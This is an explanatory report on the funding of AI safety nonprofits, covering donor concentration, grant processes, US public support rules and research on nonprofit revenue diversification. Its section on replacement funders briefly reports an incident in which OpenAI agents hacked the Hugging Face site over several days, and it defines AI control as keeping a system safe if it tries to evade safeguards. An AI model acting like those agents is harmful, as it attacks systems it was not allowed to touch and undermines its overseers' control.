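# Donor dependence and organizational fragility in AI safety nonprofits

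## How AI safety nonprofits get their money

AI safety nonprofits try to reduce the harm advanced artificial intelligence could do. Most of their money comes from grants by wealthy donors and the foundations those donors set up. One couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supplies a large part of it. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) advises them on where to give.

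AI safety nonprofits do quite varied work. Redwood Research is a research group best known for "AI control", which means ways to keep an AI system safe to use even if it tries to get around its safeguards. METR evaluates AI models by measuring how long a task they can finish by themselves. Encode campaigns for AI legislation. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) trains newcomers by pairing them with experienced researchers.

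Few AI safety nonprofits have much to sell, so most rely on donations. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is a fairly typical case. Governments and newspapers cite its figures, but as Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) points out, there is often little commercial incentive to produce such data.

### From donor to grantee

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and left to start the software company Asana. Tuna was a reporter at the Wall Street Journal. In 2011 they founded Good Ventures, a foundation through which they mean to give away the vast majority of their wealth. Moskovitz and Tuna say in *Our Story* that the foundation has so far given more than $5 billion to causes ranging from malaria to AI.

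Good Ventures never built the usual foundation staff. Tuna told Stanford PACS, Stanford University's center on philanthropy, that the couple instead worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to create a separate adviser, whose research other donors could also use. That adviser became Coefficient Giving. For most of its history, its people worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). To attract other donors, Coefficient Giving (2025) announced along with its new name that it was turning its internal programs into funds that anyone giving on a large scale could join. It directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

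Coefficient Giving's staff investigate grants and decide which to approve, but a legally separate organization generally pays for them. The company that employs the staff sends this payer a formal recommendation. The payer may be a sister entity, the Good Ventures Foundation, or an outside institution such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. It runs its own legal checks and formally makes the final decision, but in practice the decision is made earlier. Coefficient's *Grantmaking Process* reports that over 99.5% of the grants its staff conditionally approved were funded.

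Some money also passes through a regrantor, which raises funds from larger donors and distributes them in smaller grants. BlueDot Impact began in 2022 as a provider of AI safety courses. In 2025 Coefficient gave it $25.6 million over three years. In September 2026 Coefficient handed its grant program for people changing careers to BlueDot, along with money to run it. A software engineer who retrains on a BlueDot grant may therefore be living on Moskovitz and Tuna's money without having dealt with Coefficient.

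### The other funders

The best-known regrantor was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which gave to individuals and very new projects. From 2017 it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). The average grant was a little over $40,000. The LTFF closed in August 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund replaced it, starting with about $1 million.

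The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grant rounds. For most of its history, it has done so on behalf of a single donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Longview Philanthropy advises rich donors and runs some funds of its own. Manifund is a website where projects post public proposals and regrantors with their own budgets can fund them within days. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mainly funds academic research. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in the company OpenAI, has only recently begun to fund what it calls AI resilience.

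AI safety nonprofits get very little of their money from small donors. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which was open to anyone, raised $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Longview is now closing the fund.

The table shows Coefficient Giving's own figures, from *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), alongside estimates from the November 1, 2026 version of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of funders. The table leaves out two of the smallest funders in the digest.

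| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (own figures) | $168M | $351M | over $1B |
| Coefficient Giving (Manifund's estimate) | – | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | – | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic (Swiss foundation) | – | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation (pooled fund for Europe and Asia) | – | – | $100M |
| SFF | $41M | $35M | $64M |
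| Lightcone Commons (new pooled rounds on SFF's model) | – | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | – | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | – | $10M | $20M |
| Manifund | – | $6M | $8M |
| LTFF, then Transformative AI Fund | $5–6M | $1.2M | $4M |

The two counts of Coefficient's giving measure different things. Coefficient adds up what it committed to technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", meaning the training and support of people who might work on the problem. Manifund adds up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, one of which also pays for work on catastrophic risks other than AI. The lists are also incomplete. They omit Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, the $160 million it approved in 2026 for Resolution, a new alignment research organization.

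Commitments made in one year can also fund several years of work. Coefficient's 2026 total includes a $68 million renewal for Epoch that has to last three years and more than $70 million for Redwood over two. Commitments are also spread unevenly over time. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

The 2025 estimates for all the funders that Manifund lists total roughly $566 million, and Coefficient accounts for 72% of that. The 2026 forecasts total about $1.85 billion, with Coefficient's share falling to 54%, though I would not rely on that decline.

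The $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation is extrapolated from grants the foundation said in June it was finalizing. It had not published a list of those grants by November 1. The $200 million figure for Longview comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Some money is counted twice because one funder on the list gives through another.

Some of these funders also share a donor. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second donor to SFF's main round and supplied $29.03 million of the $63.13 million it recommended. He also put money into the first round of Lightcone Commons. An organization with grants from Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons may therefore still get most of its budget from Moskovitz. SFF's row also includes money for causes other than AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the AI share of that year's money at 86%.

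In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), Lewars writes that Coefficient gives at least ten times as much as almost any other AI safety funder. That is about right for 2025, with the exception of Longview, which gave roughly a seventh as much as Coefficient. If the 2026 forecasts hold, the OpenAI Foundation will give a quarter as much as Coefficient, and Longview a fifth. Lewars runs an advisory firm for donors, so he has an interest in there being more funders, which he openly acknowledges. His preferred test is sensible. He asks whether anyone else could take over as a grantee's majority funder if the main one left. Funders' shares of the whole field can't answer that for a particular group. Coefficient says many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source.

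### The life of a grant

Most Coefficient grants begin with an invitation. A staff investigator identifies a person or group, has a first conversation with them, and writes a short note for senior colleagues. Coefficient also holds open calls for proposals on particular subjects, and applicants who respond to these can skip the first step.

The investigator then asks what the group would do with the money, what could go wrong, and how it would use grants of different sizes. This investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, though complex or multi-year commitments usually take four to six months. A longer write-up goes to managers and senior leadership, who often decide within a week or two. After that, the payer does its checks. In 2024, the median wait from approval to payment was 22 days for US nonprofits other than universities and 76 days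 for universities abroad.

Coefficient has since tried to speed this up. By September 2026, a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. The fastest example it gives is a $10 million grant to help the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute, which it approved 12 days after the first conversation. That case is exceptional, and a small group without his standing should probably plan on the slower figures.

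Every grant has a term, the period it is meant to cover, but the length isn't standard across the field. Redwood's latest grant runs for two years and Epoch's for three, while many smaller grants last a year. During the term, the investigator usually checks in about every six months and by default doesn't ask for formal written reports.

A grant that is eligible for renewal goes through another investigation, sometimes a shorter one, near the end of its term. Coefficient's farm animal team, which describes its practice in more detail than the AI teams do, aims to start at least three months before the grant closes, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*. But a three-month investigation, two weeks for a decision and 22 days for payment add up to more than four months. A grantee whose renewal took that long would need savings to cover the gap, even if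 it was approved.

Anyone can apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Applications first go to a panel of about 40 "speculators", who can quickly approve early grants from their own budgets. Receiving one of these grants guarantees a place in the next main round. In that round, part-time evaluators (twelve in 2025) each draw a curve for every application, showing how much good they think each additional dollar would do. The donor draws similar curves for how far to trust each evaluator. Software combines the two sets of curves into suggested grant amounts, which the donor can adjust.

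Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can hardly budget around the outcome of a funding round. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports $34.33 million in recommendations against a forecast of $10–20 million, and the 2026 round exceeded its forecast by even more. The extra money was welcome, but organizations could not plan hires around it in advance. SFF closed applications for the 2026 round in April and published the results on September 30. Three days later, it publicly withdrew one of the recommendations.

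In 2025, SFF recommended $548,000 for METR, of which $428,000 was a matching pledge, payable only as METR raised money from other donors. SFF uses these pledges partly to make its grantees less reliant on its funding.

### What the money may pay for

A nonprofit can spend a restricted grant only on a named project. It can spend an unrestricted grant, which funders usually label "general support" or "core support", on anything within its mission, including rent, accountants and a reserve for bad years. The difference matters most when income falls, because a group can be short of money for salaries while holding a large balance that it is allowed to spend only on a conference.

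A grant labeled "general support" or "core support" may still be restricted to one part of an organization's work. SFF's 2025 grant to METR was for "general support" and was unrestricted. Its grant to the RAND Corporation, a large research institute, was for "general support" of one center there. The center could use the money freely, but RAND could not move it to another department. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists a similar grant of $150,000 over 12 months in 2026, described as "core support" but limited to a single series of scientific dialogues.

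Many projects are too new or too small to have a legal body that can accept charitable grants. They use fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives the money on the project's behalf, keeps the accounts, takes legal responsibility, and usually charges a fee. When SFF recommended $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, a program for aspiring researchers, the receiving charity was Ashgro, Inc., which was also the listed recipient for six other projects in the same round. Sponsorship saves a small team months of paperwork, but trouble at the sponsor can delay money for every project it hosts, even those with many donors.

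US tax law also distinguishes between two kinds of nonprofit, named after sections of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a charity. Donors can deduct their gifts to it from taxable income, and foundations can fund it easily, but it may do only limited lobbying and must stay out of election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" organization. It may lobby without limit in pursuit of its mission and take some part in elections, but donors can't deduct their gifts to it, and private foundations face tight restrictions on funding it.

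Groups that want both sets of advantages often run two organizations. For example, the Center for AI Safety is a charity, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund is its advocacy arm. In 2025 SFF recommended $289,000 for the charity and $772,000 for the advocacy arm.

Advocacy groups have fewer possible funders than the table suggests. Coefficient can support some projects that involve lobbying, through whichever of its payers can legally do so. The LTFF had more difficulty funding such work because it was part of a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. *Closing the LTFF* (2026), written by one of its managers, lists grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to policy among those that took a disproportionate amount of time and legal risk. Over the years, the manager had begun to rule grants in or out based on what the host charity could handle. Most of the LTFF's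 remaining money went into the first round of Lightcone Commons, which does not require applicants to be charities.

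## What donor dependence is and why it might make an organization fragile

An organization depends on a donor if it could not continue its main work without that donor's money and could not readily replace the donor. A group that gets 90% of its income from one foundation isn't dependent if three others would gladly take over. But a group may well be dependent on a foundation that provides only 30% of its income, if that money pays for the computers its research runs on and nobody else funds computers.

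Revenue concentration is a simpler idea than donor dependence. It describes how unevenly an organization's income is spread across its sources, and anyone with the accounts can calculate it. Dependence has to be estimated because it also involves what other funders would do in a situation that hasn't happened yet. Most statistical research on nonprofits measures concentration, which is only a rough proxy for dependence.

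Some organizations limit their dependence on a donor in advance. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that helped create Coefficient, takes money from it, but GiveWell (2017) reports capping what Coefficient and Good Ventures contribute to its operations at 20% of its operating expenses. If both withdrew, GiveWell would lose at most a fifth of that budget.

### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of income concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists first used for trade and for market shares. It is the sum of the squares of each source's share of total income. An organization with a single source scores 1, and one with many small sources scores close to 0.

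Suppose three foundations supply 70%, 20% and 10% of a group's income. Its score depends heavily on what counts as a separate source.

| What counts as one source | Calculation | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Each foundation | 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² | 0.54 |
| Each type of income (here, only grants) | 1² | 1.00 |
| Each original donor, if the 20% comes from a regrantor that the main funder pays for | 0.9² + 0.1² | 0.82 |

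Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same score. The group effectively has about 1.9 funders by the first count and 1.2 by the last. The last count is the most useful for AI safety because Moskovitz's money can reach the same grantee through Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons.

Researchers usually have to count revenue sources by type, because US tax data are grouped that way. Chikoto, Ling and Neely (2016), in *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research*, give an example of the differences between organizations that this can hide. One organization has sources worth $1, $49 and $50, and another has sources worth $25, $25 and $50. If a researcher combines the first two sources, both organizations score 0.50 on the index. If each source is counted separately, they score 0.49 and 0.375.

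Chikoto and colleagues calculated the index for 103,701 US nonprofits using three, four, seven and thirteen types of income. They found that using fewer types often understated how concentration relates to financial health. But even the thirteen-type version puts all direct gifts from individuals and foundations in one category, so a group funded by one foundation would get the same score as a group funded by fifty.

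Redwood's tax filings, summarized in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, show that an index based on types of income can be badly misleading. In 2022 contributions made up 99.4% of Redwood's income, which gives an index of 0.99. In 2024 Redwood spent $2.9 million but took in only $22,060, $9,659 of it from contributions. By then the index had dropped to 0.51, which wrongly suggests healthy diversification.

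### Whether another funder could take over

The donor adviser Jack Lewars proposes a more direct test, which is whether any other funder could become the majority funder if the main one left.

Redwood's latest grant from Coefficient Giving, for example, is worth at least $35 million a year. To keep Redwood at that size, a new majority funder would have to give more than $17.5 million a year.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) would struggle to replace Redwood's Coefficient grant. SFF expected to give $20–40 million in 2026 across all its rounds, including separate ones for climate change and animal welfare. The yearly amount of Redwood's grant is above the middle of that range and slightly more than the $34.92 million that SFF's entire 2025 round was due to distribute, according to SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025).

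SFF's main round in 2026 was much larger than forecast, but without Moskovitz's contribution it came to $34.1 million, a little less than Redwood's $35 million. SFF would have had to give Redwood about half of that to become the majority funder.

On the 2026 forecasts, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation could each afford $17.5 million, which would be less than a tenth of either one's expected giving. But Redwood could hardly present its investigations of OpenAI as independent if most of its money came from a foundation with a large stake in the company. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped conduct one such investigation, of an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, over several days. Redwood could turn to Longview instead, but Longview mainly advises other donors and would need to persuade some of them to give.

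Redwood probably is dependent on Coefficient at its new size. Its position was different in 2024, when half of its spending was about $1.5 million, an amount several funders could have covered. Each year, the new grant provides about twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024. As Coefficient's funding for Redwood grows, fewer funders could replace it.

Lewars's test is too strict because three or four funders might together replace a main funder that none of them could replace alone. It is also too lenient because it sets no deadline, so an organization could pass even if its new majority funder would arrive only after the staff had left.

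### The US public support test

US tax law has its own test for reliance on a few donors. It divides 501(c)(3) organizations into public charities and private foundations. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Decoding the Public Support Test* explains that private foundations get their money mainly from one or a few sources. They face stricter rules and are more trouble for other foundations to fund, so a research or advocacy group usually wants to be a public charity. Churches, schools and hospitals qualify automatically, but most AI safety charities have to show public support.

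The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025) require at least one third of a charity's support over a five-year period to come from the general public, governments or other public charities. Gifts from any one person, company or private foundation count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support. Spouses and certain other related donors count as one donor.

If the three foundations in the earlier example gave the group $7 million, $2 million and $1 million over the five years, the cap would be $200,000 per donor. Only $600,000 of the $10 million total, or 6%, would count, so the group would fail the test.

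The organization would still fail the one-third rule if thousands of small donors replaced the two smaller foundations. The donors' 30% would count in full, but the main foundation would add only 2%, for a total of 32%.

At 32% the group could use a fallback test, which requires only 10% public support plus other evidence that the charity is publicly supported. For example, the IRS considers whether the charity continuously raises money from the public and whether its board represents broad public interests. A charity may also leave "unusual grants" out of the calculation. These are large, unexpected gifts from disinterested donors that would otherwise endanger its status.

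The 2% cap doesn't apply to money from governments or from charities that are themselves publicly supported. If the $7 million had come from such a charity, all of it would count, and the group would pass easily with 74%.

Which legal entity pays a grant can therefore matter more than whose money it is. Coefficient Giving lists several payers for the grants it recommends. One is the Good Ventures Foundation, whose grants fall under the cap. Another is Coefficient Giving Advisors, Inc., a public charity whose grants could count in full if it is publicly supported. Others are donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity from which a donor recommends gifts. When Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy, it put the Good Ventures Foundation first in its list of the most common payers.

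The choice of payer can help only to a limited extent. Under an older IRS text, the exemption does not cover money that a donor has earmarked for a particular grantee and that another charity merely passes on.

New charities don't have to pass the public support test until their sixth tax year. A charity that meets the one-third rule one year also keeps its status for the next. After that, a charity that fails both versions of the test and doesn't qualify by another route becomes a private foundation. Redwood's filings on ProPublica begin in 2021. If that was its first year as a charity, the test first applies in 2026, the year of its largest grant.

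The test gives groups a practical reason to look for more donors, but passing it is poor evidence of independence. A group funded entirely by Moskovitz and Tuna could pass if their money came through the right kind of charity. A group with three unrelated foundations as funders could fail, even if any one of them would replace funding lost from the others.

### The argument that dependence makes an organization fragile

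The worry about dependence rests on four premises.

1. One funder pays for most of an organization's work, and no other funder could readily take its place.
2. Finding replacement money would take longer than the organization's runway, meaning the months it can keep paying its costs from money in hand or firmly promised.
3. The funder may stop paying for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work.
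4. The organization cannot shrink to what it can still afford and recover later.

If all four premises are true, a single decision made outside an organization can end it, however good its work is. The argument does not show how often this happens. It fails for any group that can make one of the premises false, for instance by finding a second large funder or saving enough to keep operating while it looks for one.

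Finding new money can be slow. A Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round takes six to eight months, and SFF pays only after it has announced the results. A group that learned in May 2026 that its main funder was leaving would have missed the April 22 deadline for SFF's main round. If the 2027 round keeps to the same calendar, the group would get an answer in September 2027, sixteen months after learning that its funder was leaving.

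Faster grants are available, but they are smaller. Most groups that win a speculation grant from SFF receive the money within a month of approval. Lightcone Commons plans four rounds a year, which should shorten the wait. Coefficient is among the quicker large funders, but that doesn't help a group that has just lost Coefficient's funding.

Funders can leave for reasons unrelated to the grantee. The donor's fortune may shrink, the lawyers may become more cautious, or the one staff member who understood the work may change jobs. In the early 2020s, the assets available to Open Philanthropy fell by half, then recovered half of the loss. Donor dependence would be less of a concern if funders only stopped paying for work they thought was poor, as they ought to do. In practice, lack of money and low opinion of the work are hard to separate as causes, because a funder with less money will first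 cut the grants it rates lowest.

The claim that an organization can't shrink and recover is the easiest to doubt, and Redwood is again the useful example. Its filings on ProPublica show this pattern:

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.9M | $2.3M | $11.6M |
| 2022 | $12.0M | $12.8M | $10.9M |
| 2023 | $9.4M | $12.6M | $8.3M |
| 2024 | under $0.01M | $2.9M | $6.5M |

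Redwood's spending fell by more than three quarters in a year. Four of the technical staff named in the 2023 filing left during that year, and salary spending dropped from $3.3 million to about $0.7 million. Two years later, Coefficient committed more than $70 million to Redwood.

The filings don't include a reason for the steep drop in contributions in 2024. The drop may look worse than it was, because a charity that uses accrual accounting can record a multi-year grant in the year the donor promises it. Some of the fall in spending probably reflects Constellation, a shared office that Redwood used to run, so Redwood's research may have shrunk less than its total spending.

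Still, Redwood became much smaller, lived on the money it had, and later recovered. Its chief executive and chief scientist stayed throughout, which must have helped. A small research team can shrink more easily than a group with a long lease or a yearly class of trainees. Redwood also grew again on Coefficient's money, so its recovery is weak evidence of how a group would fare after its main funder had left for good.

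### The case for one committed funder

The opposite view is that one committed funder gives an organization steadier support than many small ones, because a committed funder knows the grantee, saves it the work of fundraising, makes longer grants, and has reason to rescue it in a crisis.

A funder that has followed a group for years can tell whether poor results come from a bad year or a bad organization. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is less well placed to do this because it brings in new evaluators for each round. It warns past grantees that different people will probably read their next application and that earlier funding doesn't guarantee more. Redwood, by contrast, had a close tie to Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and used to run it, sat on Redwood's board until November 2023, and Redwood's 2021 and 2022 filings list him as treasurer.

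A funder that supplies most of an organization's money gets an unusually close view of it. This can be uncomfortable for the grantee, which may start to plan around the funder's wishes. Karnofsky has called reliance on a single funder unhealthy, though he acknowledged that Open Philanthropy sometimes supplied 95% of an organization's money.

Relying on one large grant can save a lot of time. If a group replaced it with ten small ones, and each took the 20 hours that a Coefficient investigation does, the group would spend 200 hours on applications. That is about a tenth of a director's working year, not counting reporting. If the small grants lasted only a year, the director would have to repeat the work the next year.

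A main funder can also encourage a group to attempt more. Coefficient Giving now asks its strongest grantees how they could use larger budgets, including for computing power and competitive salaries. Epoch's three-year renewal is more than double what it received from Coefficient in the previous four years, and it is roughly tripling its capacity as a result. It would be hard to plan that kind of growth around a dozen one-year grants.

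The argument that a large funder is more likely to rescue a group rests mostly on incentives. If ten funders each supply a tenth of a budget, each may wait for the others to act when the group gets into trouble. A funder that supplies most of the budget knows the group will probably close unless it steps in. Redwood lost a second funder in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed without paying a $6.6 million grant. But Redwood had received about $20 million from Open Philanthropy, more than it spent in 2021 and 2022 combined, and it carried on. If Open Philanthropy had collapsed instead, it is hard to see who would have rescued Redwood.

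Whether a second funder makes an organization safer depends on how much lost income it can survive. Suppose any funder has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. A group with one funder then has a 10% chance of losing everything. A group with two funders who give equal amounts and decide independently has a 1% chance of losing everything and a 19% chance of losing at least half. If the group could live on half its income for a while, having two funders is much safer. If losing half would close it, having two funders nearly doubles the risk of closing.

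These figures assume that the two funders would leave independently. If both get their money from the same donor, the second adds much less protection. The figures also assume that every funder is equally likely to leave, which supporters of the single committed funder would reject. If that funder had only a 2% chance of leaving, a group that couldn't survive on half its income would face a 2% risk of failing with it, compared with 19% with the pair. A group that could survive on half would still do slightly better with the pair, at 1% against 2%.

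## What research on other nonprofits finds about concentrated revenue

Whether nonprofits with several funders are safer than those with one depends partly on how often each kind gets into trouble. The AI safety field has too few organizations and too short a history to show this reliably. But researchers have tracked hundreds of thousands of other US nonprofits through their tax filings, and many have studied whether those with more varied income do better.

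*Financing Canadian Charities* describes revenue diversification as accepted wisdom among consultants and financial advisers, but adds that academic research doesn't clearly support it. In a 2019 meta-analysis, ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager pooled 296 results from 40 studies and found that more diversified nonprofits were in slightly better financial health on average, though the results varied widely. In Nonprofit Quarterly, Hager and Hung write that diversification sometimes helps, sometimes makes no difference and sometimes does harm.

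They also point out that researchers use "financial health" to mean very different things, including revenue growth, steady revenue, assets, operating margin and survival. A group that lives on the same small grant for ten years has steady income but no growth. Looking at each outcome separately makes more sense.

### Four warning signs

Much of this research goes back to a 1991 paper by Howard Tuckman and Cyril Chang, who wanted to know which nonprofits a financial shock would hurt most. *Managing Risk and Growth of Nonprofit Revenue* (Denison, Yan and Butler, 2019) lists the four signs of vulnerability that Tuckman and Chang proposed: too little equity, concentrated revenue, low administrative costs, and a low or negative operating margin.

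Equity is what an organization owns minus what it owes, and a group with plenty of it can spend some or borrow against it in a bad year. A group with several sources of income can rely on the others when one fails. A group that spends little on administration has little to cut before it must cut its actual work. A group with a healthy operating margin, the share of income left after spending, can lose some income and still pay its bills.

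Redwood's 2024 finances show why it helps to read the signs together. Its operating margin was terrible because it took in almost no revenue, but its year-end net assets would have covered more than two further years at the same rate of spending.

Researchers have since tested how well the four signs predict failure, with mixed results. According to Denison and colleagues, Hager found in 2001 that the signs predicted the closure of some kinds of arts organization but not others. In 2013 Gordon, Fischer, Greenlee and Keating compared the Tuckman–Chang signs with a model for forecasting corporate bankruptcy and judged neither effective. Their predictions improved significantly when they also considered how much a nonprofit relied on commercial activities and whether its endowment was sufficient.

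### Volatility

Volatility usually means how far an organization's revenue strays from its trend. In the best-known study of it, Deborah Carroll and Keely Jones Stater used data on almost 300,000 US nonprofits from 1991 to 2003. They found that organizations that relied more equally on several types of income had steadier revenue, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket*. Stater gives the example of a university, which can fall back on tuition and donations when its endowment shrinks. Nonprofits that relied mainly on donations had more volatile revenue. But an organization's size mattered more than the variety of its income.

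William Foster of the Bridgespan Group, which advises nonprofits, concluded from the study that the first 5% or 10% of diversification matters most, so a small second source may be enough. Some of that pattern may come from how the HHI is calculated. Because the index squares each share, an organization that moves the first 10% of its income to a second type has already gone about a quarter of the way from one type to an even split among three. If a researcher assumes that every step along the index has the same effect, the first few percent will always appear to matter most.

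Chikoto and colleagues used a similar measure of volatility but found no link with diversification in their full sample, however finely they divided income.

The effect of diversifying revenue may depend on which type of income replaces which. In *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility*, Mayer, Wang and colleagues (2014) found that nonprofits that replaced some earned income with donations could expect steadier but lower revenue, while those that replaced some investment income with donations could expect steadier and higher revenue. A nonprofit already funded entirely by donations can't make either change.

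Diversification ought to help nonprofits most in a crisis. Choi (2025) tested this in *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility*, using data on 10,661 nonprofits from 2004 to 2012. Before the 2008 recession, nonprofits averaged 0.99 on Choi's volatility scale, which uses the logarithm of revenue. Those with income spread evenly over four types scored about 0.18 lower than similar nonprofits with one type.

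Choi's conclusion that this benefit disappeared in the recession is stronger than the evidence supports. In the main model, the benefit shrank by 0.05 between 2007 and 2009, a change too small to distinguish from chance. When Choi narrowed the recession to 2008 and 2009, the estimate was 0.108 and statistically significant. If that figure is a reduction from the normal-year benefit of 0.156, as the main model's design implies, diversified nonprofits were still very slightly steadier during the recession.

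Results also varied by field. Choi's category closest to AI safety is probably "public and social benefits", which includes many research institutes and advocacy groups. In that category, diversified organizations had a larger advantage during the recession than before it, but lost that advantage between 2010 and 2012.

A group that depends on one donor has more reason to fear a sudden collapse in income than ordinary ups and downs. *Nonprofit Revenue Strategy and Downside Risk* (2023) examines both risks, using data from 2008 to 2012. Its results suggest that nonprofits can reduce both by combining sources that don't fall at the same time. That could be difficult in AI safety, because several of the largest funders are giving away fortunes made in technology, and a slump in technology shares could shrink their budgets at the same time.

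Volatility is also a flawed sign of trouble. Choi's measure and the one used by Chikoto and colleagues both capture the size of a departure from trend but ignore its direction, so a windfall counts the same as a loss. Epoch's large renewal from Coefficient, for example, would make its income look less stable.

### Growth

Nonprofits with concentrated income tend to grow faster. Chikoto and colleagues measured revenue growth from 1998 to 2003, when the median organization in their sample grew 25%. Organizations with income spread evenly across types grew about 8 percentage points less over those five years than similar organizations with a single type. That difference appeared only when the researchers divided income into seven or thirteen types. Among organizations with several kinds of donated income, the gap was about 16 points on the thirteen-type measure.

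An earlier study by Chikoto and Neely found a similar pattern. According to Denison and colleagues, it found that concentration was better for growth in the short term but worse in the long term. One plausible explanation is that a new organization gains by becoming very good at raising one kind of money, then runs out of it.

Foster makes a similar case for specializing. He told Stanford Social Innovation Review that 90% of the organizations that reach $50 million get 90% of their money from a single source. The figure includes only organizations that succeeded, which makes it much less useful to a young nonprofit. Others may have relied just as heavily on one source and closed while they were still small. Foster uses "source" to mean a type of income, such as government funding or public donations, so a charity that gets 90% of its money from public donations may have a million donors.

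Nonprofits that grow fast rarely have steady income. Using tax filings from 1998 to 2003, Denison and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between a nonprofit's average yearly growth and how much that growth varied from year to year, measured by its standard deviation. They interpret this as a trade-off between risk and return, like the one investors face.

Some of that correlation may arise because a single jump in revenue raises both average growth and its standard deviation, even if the organization was never in danger. If an organization triples its revenue in one year and stays level for the next four, its growth averages 40% a year, with a standard deviation of at least 80%. AI safety groups often grow this way because one large grant can greatly increase their budgets.

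### Closure

The fragility argument is mainly about closure, which fewer researchers have studied. In *How Do Nonprofits Fail?*, Lu, Shon and Zhang (2019) followed 272,729 US charities between 2005 and 2015, of which 9,663 dissolved. They used a Cox model, which estimates how each characteristic of an organization affects its chance of closing in a given year if it has stayed open until then. The model adjusted for factors including size, age, debt, field of work and local conditions.

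Lu and colleagues divided income into contributions, program fees, investment income and everything else. Charities with income split evenly among all four closed at 60% of the rate of similar charities with only one. Very few organizations could move from one source to an even split among four, so the table shows what the same estimate implies for smaller changes.

| Mix of income types | Diversification score (0 to 1) | Closure rate compared with a single type |
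|---|---|---|
| 100% from one type | 0 | 1.00 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 25% from each of four types | 1 | 0.60 |

These differences are fairly small in absolute terms. If a charity with one type of income has a 1% chance of closing each year, a similar charity with 10% of its income from a second type would have about a 0.9% chance. With an even spread, the chance would be about 0.6%.

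The type of income also mattered slightly. Charities that earned more than half their revenue from fees closed at a rate about 6% lower than other charities. This finding is of little use to a group that publishes its research for free.

Lu and colleagues' definition of closure is a more serious limitation. They counted a charity as dissolved if it failed to file with the IRS for three years in a row, lost its tax exemption and never regained it. But a charity that closes properly sends the IRS a final return, so it wouldn't normally lose its exemption this way. Lu and colleagues would probably have missed an organization that used a last grant from its departing funder to close properly.

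The charities counted as dissolved hadn't necessarily failed. Lu and colleagues note that some nonprofits dissolve because they merge, become businesses or complete their mission. They also describe their results as correlations and don't claim that diversification caused charities to survive.

Smaller studies have produced mixed results on whether varied income helps organizations survive. In a review of this work, Lu and colleagues report that Bielefeld (1994) found that nonprofits that had dissolved had fewer income streams than survivors. Bouchard and Rousselière (2016) also found that Montreal organizations that combined several sources survived better. But Walker and McCarthy (2010) found no significant long-run advantage from varied income among community-based organizations.

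### Why the results conflict

Researchers can reach different answers from the same accounts by dividing income differently. Chikoto and colleagues looked separately at organizations with several kinds of investment income. They found no link between diversification and revenue volatility when they divided income into three broad types, but when they used thirteen, the more diversified organizations had more volatile revenue.

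*Funds' Diversification* (2019) describes a study by Lin and Wang of 501 New Jersey nonprofits between 2008 and 2011, in which the more diversified organizations reported more financial stress. Lin and Wang suggested that the benefits of diversification might take longer to appear than the crisis lasted. But the stress may have led to the diversification, because a nonprofit that has just lost a grant will look for money wherever it can.

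The same problem can make diversification look better than it is. A well-run organization finds it easier to attract several funders and is also less likely to close. Unless researchers can measure how well each organization is run, they may attribute its survival to diverse funding when the cause was good management.

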